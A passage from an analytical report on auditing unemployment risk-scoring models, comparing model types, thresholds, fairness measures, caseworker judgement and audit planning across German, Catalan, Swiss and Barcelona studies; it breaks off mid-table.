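- The type of model. They used ordinary logistic regression, penalised logistic regression (which shrinks the coefficients so that the model relies less on chance patterns), random forests and gradient boosting.
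- The training history. The models learned either from every year since 2010 or from only the last year before the test.
- The protected attributes. Sex and German nationality were either among the inputs or not.
- The policy. The service would flag the 10 per cent of spells with the highest scores, the top 25 per cent, or the middle 50 per cent, as AMAS would have done.

This gave 16 models and 48 sets of flags for each of the two test years, 2015 (86,692 spells) and 2016 (89,710 spells). Every model was trained on data from years before its test year, as it would be in real use.

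### Small differences between models, large ones between thresholds

The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a long-term spell scores higher than a shorter one, ranged from 0.69 to 0.77. The table shows the 2016 results for models trained on the full history without protected attributes.

| | Area under the ROC curve | False negative rate, top 10% | Precision, top 10% | False negative rate, top 25% | Precision, top 25% |
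| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 74% | 33% | 52% | 25% |
| Penalised regression | 0.76 | 73% | 35% | 44% | 29% |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 71% | 37% | 43% | 29% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.77 | 71% | 37% | 42% | 30% |

Ordinary logistic regression clearly performs worst, probably because many of the 157 predictors overlap. The other three models perform similarly. Adding sex and nationality never raised the area under the curve by more than 0.003, and training on a single year never lowered it by more than 0.01.

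The number of places matters far more than the choice of model. When the top 10 per cent are flagged, replacing the worst model with the best raises the share of long-term spells found from 26 to 29 per cent. Keeping the best model and flagging the top 25 per cent raises it to 58 per cent.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, show that this pattern is general. They define a prediction-access ratio, the gain from extra places divided by the gain from better predictions. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, the predictions explain a quarter of their variation, and a service has places for a fifth of people and wants to reach the worst-off fifth. It will reach about 44 per cent of them. Doubling the places raises this to about 69 per cent, while raising the explained variation from 25 to 45 per cent raises it to only about 54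 per cent. The ratio is roughly 2.4, so the extra places are better value unless they cost more than 2.4 times as much as the better model.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also found, in German jobseeker data, that improving predictions is more useful than expanding capacity to reach more people when the existing model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Their measure treats false positives as harmless, so it isn't suitable for evaluating who is assigned to a compulsory course.

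### Who gets flagged

Kern and colleagues compared groups using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of long-term unemployment spells that a model flags and the share of other spells that it does not flag. The predictions were about as accurate for women as for everyone, but less accurate for non-Germans, and least accurate for non-German men. The researchers add in a short summary of the study that accuracy dropped for non-Germans regardless of model type, inputs or training history. The drop for these groups was largest with logistic regression, particularly when it flagged 25 per cent of spells.

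The next table, from a 2021 preprint of the study, gives the statistical parity difference by nationality in 2016. A negative value means the model flagged a smaller share of non-Germans' spells than of Germans'.

| | Top 10% | Top 25% | Middle 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | −7 points | +1 point | +20 points |
| Penalised regression | −6 points | −9 points | +23 points |
| Random forest | −6 points | −13 points | +19 points |
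| Gradient boosting | −6 points | −12 points | +23 points |

About 11 per cent of non-Germans' unemployment spells and 13 per cent of Germans' actually became long-term, a difference of −2 points. Changing the policy moves the boosted model's gap by up to 35 points. Changing the type of model moves the gap by up to 14 points, and changing the training history moves it by no more than 4. An auditor who tested only logistic regression at the top 25 per cent would have reported almost no gap.

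Under both high-risk policies, the models missed non-Germans' long-term spells more often than Germans'. If the boosted model's flags were equally precise for both groups, the published figures imply that at the top 25 per cent it missed roughly 59 per cent of non-Germans' long-term spells and 39 per cent of Germans'. Under the middle policy, the models missed non-Germans' long-term spells less often than Germans'. The pattern under the high-risk policies is the opposite of the Flemish result, in which the model flagged people of foreign origin more.

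Kern and colleagues conclude that the strictest threshold reflected the true group differences most faithfully. This holds in percentage points, but a policy that flags few people leaves little room for a large difference. With the top 10 per cent flagged, the boosted model selected about 5 per cent of non-Germans' spells and 11 per cent of Germans', a ratio of less than a half. With the top 25 per cent flagged, it selected about 15 and 27 per cent, a slightly more equal ratio.

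### Why the models enlarge group differences

Part of the enlargement comes from turning scores into flags. Suppose every German had a risk of 14 per cent and every non-German a risk of 12 per cent. A threshold of 13 per cent would flag all the Germans and none of the non-Germans, turning a 2-point difference in risk into a 100-point difference in the share flagged. Real scores are spread out, so the effect is milder, but a small shift in a group's scores can still move many people across the threshold.

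In the German results, the boosted model placed about 68 per cent of non-Germans' spells in the middle half of the scores, against 45 per cent of Germans'. Only about 16 per cent of non-Germans' spells fell in the bottom quarter, against 27 per cent of Germans', and non-Germans were also scarce in the top quarter. The model seems to have been poor at distinguishing non-Germans at high risk from those at low risk. Most of its predictors summarise work, benefits and programmes in Germany, and someone who arrived two years ago has little such history, so their score stays near the average. A policy that targets the highest scores therefore selects disproportionately few non-Germans, and one that targets the middle selects disproportionately many, without anyone having intended either result.

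Non-Germans' share of unemployment spells also rose, from 7 per cent in 2010 to 21 per cent in 2016. In 2010, about 18 per cent of their spells became long-term, compared with 15 per cent of Germans', but by 2016 their spells were less likely than Germans' to become long-term. A model trained on all these years reflects an average that no longer holds. This can't be the main cause of the gaps, though, because models trained only on 2015 data produced similar ones.

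Kern and colleagues attribute the differences in how often groups are flagged to systematic prediction error, citing the higher false negative rates for non-Germans. Those rates alone don't establish systematic error, because a calibrated score will also miss more people in a group with a lower base rate or thin records. The study did not test calibration within groups, and the right fix depends on the result. Developers can correct scores that are too low, but if the records are thin, the service has to collect better ones, for example on work abroad.

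### What conditioning on education changes

Groups may be flagged at different rates because they differ in schooling, so the researchers repeated the comparison among people with a high school diploma (conditional statistical parity difference). For the boosted model in 2016, the gap between non-Germans and Germans shrank from −12 to −7 points at the top 25 per cent, and from +23 to +19 under the middle policy. The gap between women and men nearly disappeared, going from +7 to −1. With logistic regression, however, the nationality gap widened from +1 to +7 points, a difference among people with a diploma that was not visible in the first comparison.

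Conditioning on a variable such as education can explain part of a gap without necessarily justifying it. If employers ignore foreign diplomas, a German and a non-German with the same schooling don't have the same job prospects, and flagging both groups at the same rate would leave non-Germans with too little help. A comparison among diploma holders also doesn't cover people without a diploma. Models usually flag a smaller share of educated people, which limits how large a gap in percentage points can be.

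### Similar accuracy, different people

Two models can make the same number of errors but about different people. Bach and colleagues measured the overlap between models on the same German records by dividing the number of spells that both models flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The overlap between the random forest and gradient boosting was 65 per cent when each flagged the top 10 per cent of spells, and 81 per cent when each flagged the top 25 per cent. Between ordinary and penalised logistic regression, it was only 54 per cent at both thresholds.

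In 2016, each model's top 10 per cent contained 8,971 unemployment spells. About 7,100 spells were on both the random forest's list and the boosted model's, so each list had about 1,900 that the other did not. The data are a 2 per cent sample, so nationally about 190,000 spells a year would appear on only one of the two lists. For these spells, getting help would depend on which model was used, even though the two perform almost equally well.

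The models also flagged different kinds of people. At the top 10 per cent, ordinary logistic regression picked older jobseekers than the other models did, while penalised regression picked younger and lower-paid ones than the forest or the boosted model. At the top 25 per cent, both regressions flagged non-Germans more often than the two tree-based models. Many of the disagreements probably concern people close to the threshold, where any line is somewhat arbitrary. An auditor can check this by counting how many of the 16 models in the grid flag each person. If only 7 do, whether that person is flagged depends on which model is used.

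Kern and colleagues also asked whether one model treats similar people alike. Their consistency score compares each person's flag with those of the five people most similar to them:

consistency = 1 − average of |own flag − share of the five neighbours flagged|

For the boosted model in 2016, consistency was 0.93 at the top 10 per cent, 0.89 at the top 25 per cent and 0.77 under the middle policy. The middle policy has two thresholds instead of one, so more people fall near a threshold.

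These scores need a baseline. A lottery that flags a share *p* of people has an expected consistency of 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), provided the neighbours are five other people. That is 0.82 for 10 per cent, 0.63 for 25 per cent and 0.50 for 50 per cent. So 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. The boosted model beats a lottery by only 0.11 at the top 10 per cent, compared with 0.26 at the top 25 and 0.27 under the middle policy. (A service that flagged nobody would score a perfect 1.)

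### Rules against models in Catalonia

A grid should include the simple method that a model would replace. Junquera and Kern (2025), in *From rules to forests*, compared the same four types of model with the rules the Catalan employment service uses. The rules add up points for skills, experience and demand in the person's occupation, giving a score from 0 to 139. Officials chose the weights by judgement and left out earlier unemployment, which was one of the best predictors.

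The main comparison used 11,082 spells that the service had profiled with its rules in 2022. It left out people who had joined a programme, so that successful support wouldn't make a correct prediction look wrong. It also left out people who spoke neither Catalan nor Spanish, whom the service refers elsewhere. Calibration error here is the average difference between predicted and actual risk.

| | Area under the ROC curve | Calibration error |
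| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 0.593 | 22 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.646 | 12 points |
| Penalised regression | 0.648 | 12 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.696 | 7 points |
| Random forest | 0.735 | 4 points |

The rules rank people only a little better than chance. With a threshold in the middle of their scale, they caught 85 per cent of long-term spells, but the published rates imply that they flagged about 80 per cent of everyone. Flagging the same number of people at random would have caught about 80 per cent of long-term spells. The rules' designers meant them to match people with services and never presented them as forecasts.

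The ranking of the models is less certain. On all the spells that began in 2022, gradient boosting scored 0.763, the forest 0.758 and logistic regression 0.742. Calibration was much worse on these spells, with errors of 11 to 17 points, because every model overestimated the risk. The training years included 2020, when the pandemic raised the long-term share to 33 per cent, but in 2022 the share was 17 per cent. In the smaller test set it was about 36 per cent, so high risk estimates were more accurate there. The forest's 4-point error is therefore partly due to the choice of test set.

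Junquera and Kern also point out a practical flaw in how the German researchers set their thresholds. A service that scores people as they register can't know who will be in the year's top 10 per cent, so it has to fix a cut-off from earlier data. When Junquera and Kern did this, the cut-off meant for the top 10 per cent flagged about 11 per cent of the 2022 spells with the forest and 21 per cent with logistic regression, about twice as many as the service would have planned for.

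The study doesn't fully compare error rates between groups, but it does test the models on jobseekers over 45, a priority for the Catalan service. Among them, the forest missed 18 per cent of long-term spells and gradient boosting missed 23 per cent, at thresholds that flagged a large part of the register.

### Reporting only the flattering figures

The German grid produces 48 sets of flags in each of two years. With four groups and three measures of difference, that makes 1,152 figures, so someone looking for support for a particular conclusion can probably find a figure that provides it. Every statement in this table is true of the 2016 results.

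| Statement | Choice behind it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model flags Germans and non-Germans almost equally often" | Logistic regression, top 25% | This model is the least accurate, and loses most accuracy for non-Germans |
| "Non-Germans are more likely to get support" | Any model, middle 50% | The people at highest risk get none |
| "The model is 85 per cent accurate" | Gradient boosting, top 10% | Flagging nobody would be 87 per cent accurate |
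| "Similar people are treated alike, with a score of 0.96" | Logistic regression, top 10% | A lottery would score about 0.82 |

Kern and colleagues mention "fairness hacking", the deliberate use of such choices to hide unfairness, as a risk in choosing the test data. A developer who tries several measures and stops at the first acceptable one can also hide unfairness, while sincerely believing the result.

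Honest researchers also change their measures. The 2021 preprint deliberately left out error-based measures and compared only the share of each group that was flagged, in a single test year. The final version added false negative rates and a second test year, which improved the study. The preprint showed that non-Germans were flagged less often under most high-risk recipes, but not that the models missed more of their long-term unemployment spells. If the researchers had instead removed the error-based measures between versions, readers of the final version could not have known that anything was missing.

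### Writing the audit plan first

An auditor can limit this freedom by writing down the analysis before seeing any results. The plan should fix:

- the version of the model, the threshold in use and the test period
- the outcome label, and how to count people whose outcome is unknown
- the groups, how the records define them, and the smallest number of people for which the audit will report a rate
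- one main measure, with a reason based on what a flag leads to
- the size of gap that would count as a problem
- the alternatives in the grid, and how the audit will summarise them, for example by the middle result and the two extremes
- a promise to publish every row of the grid, including the four counts for each group.

If a German service offered voluntary help to the 25 per cent of people with the highest predicted risk, an audit's main measure might be the difference in false negative rates between non-German men and everyone else. The audit report could also mention that logistic regression flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates, but not as its main finding.

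The auditor should file the plan with a public archive that records the date, or with another third party. The service can make the promise more credible by sending the scores first and withholding the outcomes until the plan is public. In the meantime, the auditor can write and test the code using made-up outcomes.

A plan can commit everyone to a poor measure, so an equality body or jobseekers' representatives should see a draft. A plan also can't undo what auditors already know about the data. Auditors discover some faults only during the work, such as jobseekers in Lyngby-Taarbæk being scored on a job-search log before they knew about it. They should report such discoveries separately from the planned results and say how many other analyses they tried.

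The plan should also list the decisions that the audit won't vary. Kern and colleagues set a good example by publishing a table of 13 design decisions. They tested alternatives for four, partly tested two more and left seven fixed, including the outcome label, the treatment of missing data and model tuning. Readers can see from the table where a different choice might still overturn the findings.

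## Following the score into support and later employment

Even an audit that tests every defensible model only shows who gets flagged. Whether those people are treated fairly depends on what caseworkers do with the flags, how many programme places there are and whether the programmes work. Suppose a model has the same error rates for two groups of 1,000 jobseekers, and 200 people in each group would become long-term unemployed without help. The table follows those 200 people in each group.

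| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would become long-term unemployed | 200 | 200 |
| The model flags them | 120 | 120 |
| A caseworker accepts the flag | 96 | 72 |
| They get a place on a course | 48 | 36 |
| The course keeps them out of long-term unemployment | 12 | 6 |

The model misses 40 per cent of the people in need in both groups and flags the rest. Caseworkers accept 80 per cent of these flags in group A but only 60 per cent in group B. In each group, half of the people whose flags are accepted get a place on the course. The course works for one participant in four in group A and one in six in group B, perhaps because it is taught in a language that some of group B speak badly. As a result, the course helps 6 per cent of the people in need in group A and 3 per cent in group B, a difference that an audit of the flags alone would not detect.

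### The Swiss simulation

Zezulka and Genin used a simulation to trace the effects of risk scores through to long-term unemployment. They started with the records of 100,120 people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003, when caseworkers chose programmes at their own discretion. They kept only the German-speaking cantons, because caseworkers assigned people differently across language regions.

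Some jobseekers who got no programme had found work before a caseworker could offer them one, and counting them would make doing nothing look effective. So the researchers estimated a start date for everyone without a programme and dropped the 5,076 people who had found work before that date. This left 64,296 people, and the simulation used half of them (32,148). Long-term unemployment here means 12 months of continuous unemployment after the real or estimated start date.

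They first estimated what each programme did for each person, using a doubly robust method like the one for counterfactual error rates. On average, vocational and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, language courses by 5 and personality training by 2. Job search programmes raised it by about 3 points and employment programmes by about 2. Only 5 per cent of the people in the simulation had taken a vocational, computer or language course, while 18 per cent had been in a job search programme, the most common kind of support.

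Next they built three risk scores with logistic regression. The first had no fairness constraint. The second had to flag women and men at similar rates (statistical parity), and the third had to flag similar shares of the women and men who became long-term unemployed (equal opportunity, or similar false negative rates). At a cut-off of 50 per cent, among people who became long-term unemployed, the unconstrained score flagged a share of women 17 percentage points higher than the share of men. The equal opportunity score cut that gap to 4 points. All three scores were 64 to 65 per cent accurate, so most auditors of predictions would prefer a constrained one.

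The simulation then queued people for programmes. One version, modelled on Flanders, put those with the highest risk first. The other, modelled on Austria, started with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, from highest to lowest, and put everyone else behind them in random order. Each person got either the programme that would help them most, if it had a free place, or a random one.

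To forecast long-term unemployment in a group *a* under a new policy, the researchers use this formula:

P_new(*Y* = 1 | *a*) = Σ P_old(*Y* = 1 | *a*, *x*, *d*) × P_old(*x* | *a*) × P_new(*d* | *a*, *x*)

The sum runs over all combinations of characteristics *x* and programmes *d*. The first factor is how often people with characteristics *x* became long-term unemployed after programme *d* in the past, and the second is how common those people are in the group. The third is the chance that the policy gives them that programme, and only this factor changes with the policy. For example, suppose 60 per cent of women have a vocational qualification, and a course lowers their risk of long-term unemployment from 30 to 25 per cent and that of the other women from 50 to 40 per cent. If one in ten women with a qualification and one in ten without get a place, 37.3 per cent of all women become long-term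 unemployed. If the same number of places all go to women without a qualification, the figure is 37.0 per cent.

The table shows the main results, as percentages who became long-term unemployed. People got their most effective available programme unless the row says otherwise.

| Policy | Places | All | Women | Men | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers' actual choices | As in 2003 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 |
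| Highest risk first | As in 2003 | 38.6 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 |
| Highest risk first, equal opportunity | As in 2003 | 38.6 | 40.9 | 36.8 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk first | As in 2003 | 38.6 | 40.5 | 37.1 | 3.4 |
| Highest risk first, random programme | As in 2003 | 40.0 | 42.1 | 38.5 | 3.6 |
| Highest risk first | Five times as many | 34.6 | 35.1 | 34.2 | 0.9 |
| Highest risk first, equal opportunity | Five times as many | 34.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 3.0 |
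| Middle risk first | Five times as many | 34.6 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| Highest risk first, random programme | Five times as many | 38.3 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 2.2 |

The fairness constraint widened the gap between women and men. It pulled women's scores towards men's, which understated women's risk and moved them back in the queue for the effective courses. With the number of places available in 2003, the constraint led to roughly 70 more women and 70 fewer men becoming long-term unemployed in the simulation. With five times as many places, the unconstrained score nearly closed the gap, but most of it remained under the constrained score. The statistical parity score gave similar results.

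Zezulka and Genin also say that the constraints undermine efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall. Their tables don't support this. The constraints changed who benefited, but the overall rate stayed within 0.1 points of the rate without them.

Whether the queue started with people at the highest or middle risk hardly mattered either. The highest-risk-first policy did slightly better on the gaps between women and men and between foreigners and Swiss citizens. The second gap fell from 15.8 points to 9.5, against 9.7 under the middle-first policy. Zezulka and Genin conclude that withholding training from people at the highest risk is no more efficient. Their conclusion is fair, but their middle-first policy is milder than AMAS would have been. It starts at the 70th percentile and works down, so the scarce effective courses go to people whose risk is still fairly high. Choosing the right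 programme made a much bigger difference (1.4 points) than the order of the queue, and adding places made the biggest (4 points).

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The records must contain everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the outcome. The Swiss data are unusually good here, because they include information on each caseworker and the caseworker's own rating of the client's prospects. The programmes must also work as well under the new policy as under the old. That is hard to believe when a computer course grows fivefold, since its graduates will compete for the same jobs. And the mix of people who register must stay the same.

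The results also look more precise than they are. Only 858 people in the data took a vocational course, so the margin of error on their long-term unemployment rate alone is about 3 points either way. Yet the paper reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of −11.12 to −11.12 for the course's effect. The simulation also appears to use the same estimates to choose a person's programme and to calculate how well it worked, so chance overestimates of a programme's effect count as gains. The difference between gaps of 3.2 and 3.4 points means little. The difference between 0.9 and 3.0 is more convincing, but it comes from the scenario with the least believable assumption.

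### Targeting by risk or by benefit

A risk score ranks jobseekers by how likely they are to become long-term unemployed without help. Ranking them by expected benefit requires an estimate of how much a programme would lower that risk. Suppose a course would lower one jobseeker's risk from 80 to 76 per cent and another's from 55 to 40 per cent. If only one place is available, targeting by risk gives it to the first jobseeker, whereas targeting by benefit gives it to the second, because the course would lower their risk by 15 percentage points rather than 4.

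Choosing the first jobseeker may be reasonable if the service cares more about people who are worse off, but it would have to value each point of risk removed from them almost four times as highly. A service that uses a risk score doesn't have to state this preference. *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* (Körtner and Bach, 2023) makes it explicit. According to *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025), Körtner and Bach build the decision maker's aversion to inequality into the calculation that assigns people to programmes. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, their paper shows that such an allocation could reduce historical differences in risk between groups.

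Bearth and colleagues ask instead that women and men, and Swiss and foreign jobseekers, have the same chance of being assigned to each programme. Using the same Swiss records from 2003, they estimated how many months each person would work in the 31 months after the start of each programme. They then looked for assignment rules that would produce the most months in work, including some small decision trees that a caseworker could read. The last column of the table gives Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the programme a person gets depends on their sex and nationality, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

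| Assignment rule | Months in work | Cramér's V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.07 |
| A computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0.00 |
| The best programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.10 |
| The same, adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.03 |
| Decision tree using sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.46 |
| Decision tree without them | 17.88 | 0.27 |
| Decision tree, adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.08 |

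Leaving out sex and nationality removed less than half of the disparity between the groups, because the tree could still use age, education and previous earnings, which differ between them. The adjustment replaces each of these facts with the person's rank among people of the same sex and nationality. A foreign woman who earned more than 60 per cent of foreign women then counts the same as a Swiss man who earned more than 60 per cent of Swiss men. The researchers then convert the ranks back into years and francs to keep the rule readable. This gives each of the four groups its own cut-offs, so a caseworker has to know someone's sex and nationality to apply the rule, which could be a legal problem.

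Bearth and colleagues conclude that fairness costs little here. It does, but mainly because the trees had so little to lose. The fair tree beats a computer course for everyone by 0.009 months, or about a quarter of a day. The comparison with caseworkers is even less informative, since every simulated rule put everyone on a programme, while caseworkers had the budget to send only about a quarter. Of the 3.6 months by which the best rule beats the caseworkers, 3.3 come from simply giving everyone a computer course. Personal assignment adds 0.3. The simulation can't show how well caseworkers would have done with unlimited places. (It also can't show what a computer course is worth today.)

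Equal shares in each programme aren't always fair, as Bearth and colleagues acknowledge. If a service offers courses in the local language, it makes no sense to send natives and foreigners in equal proportions. The adjustment also left some people worse off than the tree that only left out sex and nationality. About 5 per cent of people lost between one and two months of work on average, and another 5 per cent gained about as much. Both groups were older and had earned less than the rest, so the adjustment mostly shifted benefits among people who were already struggling.

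### More places or better predictions

The Swiss simulations suggest that the number of places matters more than the order in which jobseekers are given them. Adding places usually also helps more than improving predictions, as the German results on thresholds showed. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained a model on unemployment spells from 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells from 2015. It explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is normal for such models. With places for 10 per cent of jobseekers, it identified 28 per cent of those who became long-term unemployed. With places for 25 per cent, it identified 56 per cent, almost the same as the best models of Kern and colleagues.

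They also calculated how much extra capacity a service needs to make up for wrong predictions. To reach three-quarters of the people most at risk, it must see a share of all jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than that group's share. In Germany, where 15 per cent of spells become long-term, that means seeing about 40 per cent of all jobseekers.

A decision tree with four levels of questions, simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper, found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk than the full model. A service could make up for this by seeing a few more people.

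*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* looks at which data a service should pay for. It divides the German records into five kinds: personal details and residence, the weeks just before registration, the last job, employment history, and past dealings with the employment agency, such as benefits and earlier job searches. Most of the gain came from the last kind. If each kind of data costs as much as places for another 5 per cent of jobseekers, as the paper assumes for illustration, the service should buy the most informative data first and spend the rest of its budget on places.

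A rule based only on agency history would be cheap and easy to explain, but it would give the service the least information about new arrivals and school-leavers, whose prospects are already hard to predict. Neither German study checks whether extra data or extra places help some groups more than others, so an auditor should repeat the calculation for each group before recommending either.

Both studies also count the people a service reaches but don't measure how much it helps them. If 150 of 1,000 jobseekers would become long-term unemployed, a service that sees 100 people reaches 42 of those 150, and one that sees 250 reaches 84. If a caseworker's attention prevents one case in five, the service prevents about 8 cases with 100 places and 17 with 250. But if the same caseworkers have to see all 250 people, each person gets less than half the time. If that halves the effect, the service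 still prevents only about 8 cases. More places are worth adding only if there are enough staff to support the people in them, and the German figures don't measure how much an extra hour with a caseworker achieves.

### What caseworkers know

Research on profiling often assumes that models forecast better than caseworkers. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* refers to studies that found this, citing the international comparison by Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven and Junquera and Kern's Catalan study. The Catalan study is good evidence against the Catalan employment service's points system, but it does not assess the judgement of a person who has just talked to the jobseeker.

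Some evidence suggests that such judgement is useful. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared three ways into counselling in Flanders: selection by the algorithm, selection by counsellors, and jobseekers volunteering. Counsellors appeared to have valuable information about people's prospects that the score did not capture. Models may still be more accurate overall, because a counsellor who predicts less accurately on average can still know something important about an individual, such as a recent job offer.

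The algorithm accounted for only a small fraction of the cases in which people got counselling. Ernst and colleagues' data cover 2020 to 2023, well after the Flemish audit that found large differences in error rates by origin. If few people get counselling because of their score, those error rates describe a small part of how the service distributes help, and most of the rest depends on whom counsellors choose and who asks. People who know the system and speak the language well probably ask more often, and an audit of the score would not detect that.

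A caseworker can know who is at risk without knowing what will help. Zezulka and Genin cite studies from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which assignment to programmes was about as good as random. The Swiss records hint at the same thing. Caseworkers rated each client's employability from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the average rating was between 1.83 and 1.98 for every programme and for clients assigned to none. Caseworkers don't seem to have matched programmes closely to clients' prospects. They may have chosen programmes for other reasons, such as a client's wishes or the next free start date.

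These records contain both the caseworker's rating and 36 months of later employment data, so an auditor could also use them to test the calibration of caseworkers' forecasts directly. The auditor would compare how often women and men, or citizens and foreigners, with the same rating later found work.

How caseworkers use a score is harder to measure than how often they agree with it. In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) studied how far counsellors in Portugal stay attached to a decision, or detach themselves from it, when a system estimates the risk for them. They used several research methods and found that putting data-driven decisions into practice in a public agency was complicated. A counsellor who accepts 95 per cent of the scores may have considered each one carefully or may have stopped checking them. An auditor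 can tell the difference by showing the score to some counsellors only after they have recorded their own judgement. If those who see the score first agree with it far more often, it is strongly influencing their judgement.

### Do caseworkers correct the errors that fall on particular groups?

Employment services often defend an imperfect score by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. This would protect a group only if caseworkers corrected more of the errors that affect it. No published study seems to have tested whether they do, although a test needs only the original flag, the caseworker's decision and the outcome.

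Suppose 200 people in each of two groups need help, and the model misses 60 of them in group A and 100 in group B. If caseworkers then spot 30 of the missed people in each group, the share still missed falls from 30 to 15 per cent in group A and from 50 to 35 per cent in group B. The difference stays at 20 points, and people in group B are now more than twice as likely as those in group A to be overlooked. To make the shares equal, caseworkers would have had to find 70 of the missed people in group B.

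Caseworkers also remove correct flags and add people who would have found work anyway, so the auditor should count both the errors they fix and the errors they introduce. When support helps someone find work, a caseworker's correct decision to add that person can look wrong, as can a model's correct flag. Estimates of what would have happened without support are therefore again a better basis for judging these decisions than the recorded outcomes.

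### Equal totals in Barcelona

No published audit has followed a risk score for long-term unemployment through every stage in this way, but one has done so for a related service. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined how Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, picks candidates for employers' vacancies. An analyst turns the employer's wishes into search terms, runs the search on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and puts together a shortlist. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

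Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates were less equal, but an auditor who compared only registrations and hires would have missed this and judged the system fair.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
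| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, and the ratio for women was below that for full-time jobs and for jobs with mid-range salaries. For ages 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. The data included no one over 55, a group that makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The auditors couldn't tell whether the agency wasn't reaching these people or somebody had removed them from the file.

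Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.9 per cent, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so many vacancies must have had no recorded salary, and women may have fared differently in those. The data don't cover skills or experience. The reassuring total is also weak, because the agency doesn't systematically collect data on what employers do after receiving a shortlist, and there may have been few hires to count.

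The audit's most useful finding for other services may be the information it found missing. The agency did not record analysts' search terms, the people their searches left out or the reasons for rejecting candidates. TalentClue's maker did not disclose how the platform matched and ranked people. Galdón-Clavell could therefore show that gaps existed but not whether the candidates, the platform or the analysts had caused them.

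### Auditing the whole process

An audit of a risk score can avoid this if the service records every step with its date and uses the same anonymous number for each person throughout. The records should include everyone who registered, not only those the model scored.

| Step | What the service should record | What to compare between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | Score, model version, threshold, and the reason if there is no score | Share without a score, error rates, calibration |
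| First contact | When the service tried to reach the person, how, and whether it succeeded | Waiting time at the same score |
| Caseworker's decision | The judgement before and after seeing the score, with a reason for any change | Share of errors corrected and introduced |
| Offer | Programmes with free places that day, the one offered, and who suggested it | Chance of an offer of an effective programme |
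| Take-up | Refusals and reasons, start and end dates, any sanction | Refusals, dropouts and sanctions |
| Later employment | Days worked each month, wages, type of contract, and other reasons for leaving the register | Effect of the same programme on each group |

For each group, the auditor divides the number of people who pass each step by the number who reached it. Gaps that look small at each step can compound into a large one. If group B passes each of four steps at 90 per cent of group A's rate, its overall rate is only 66 per cent of group A's. Gaps can also cancel out. If caseworkers pass over women and courses then accept a larger share of the women who remain, the totals for women and men may match even though many women never had a chance of a place.

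Groups may differ in how much help they need, so the auditor should compare people with similar risks across groups. The auditor can use the score to match them only if it is calibrated within each group.

It is harder to find out what the help achieved. People just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so if those above it do better later, being flagged probably helped. This comparison needs many people and measures the effect only for those near the threshold. When there are more suitable people than places, a lottery among those with similar scores gives clearer evidence, and it is hardly less fair than letting a fraction of a percentage point decide. Zezulka and Genin also recommend some randomisation, so that a service can evaluate its policy afterwards. With estimates of each programme's effect on each group, the auditor can use their formula to compare the present policy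 with others before they are tried.

The follow-up should last at least two years, because people on a long course have less time to look for work and do badly at first. When Bearth and colleagues counted only the later months, their rules sent more people to vocational training and fewer to computer courses. A shorter follow-up would have favoured the wrong programme for some people.

A job may also be the wrong measure for people with serious health or social problems. In the University of Copenhagen's news item on job centres, Naja Holten Møller suggests that clarifying time frames quickly may be a better goal for the most vulnerable. For them, the auditor could measure how long the service took to decide what happens next.

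Audits need to report figures for each year separately. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the rates fell by half, from about 18 to 9 per cent. An auditor who looked at only one of these years would have reported a serious problem in 2017 or a minor one in 2022. The lower rates account for part of the narrowing, but the gap also became much smaller in relative terms.

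## Acting on what an audit finds

An employment service can respond to an adverse finding in several ways, each addressing a different fault. It can change the outcome label or the data, recalibrate the scores, move the threshold, restrict what caseworkers may use the scores for, or withdraw them.

| What the audit found | Remedy it supports | Why an easier remedy would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
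| The label counts people who gave up looking as successes, and one group has more of them | Correct the label and retrain the model | Moving the threshold would equalise errors that are partly imaginary |
| The same score means a higher real risk in one group | Recalibrate, or add the information the model lacks | One new threshold for everyone leaves the difference in place |
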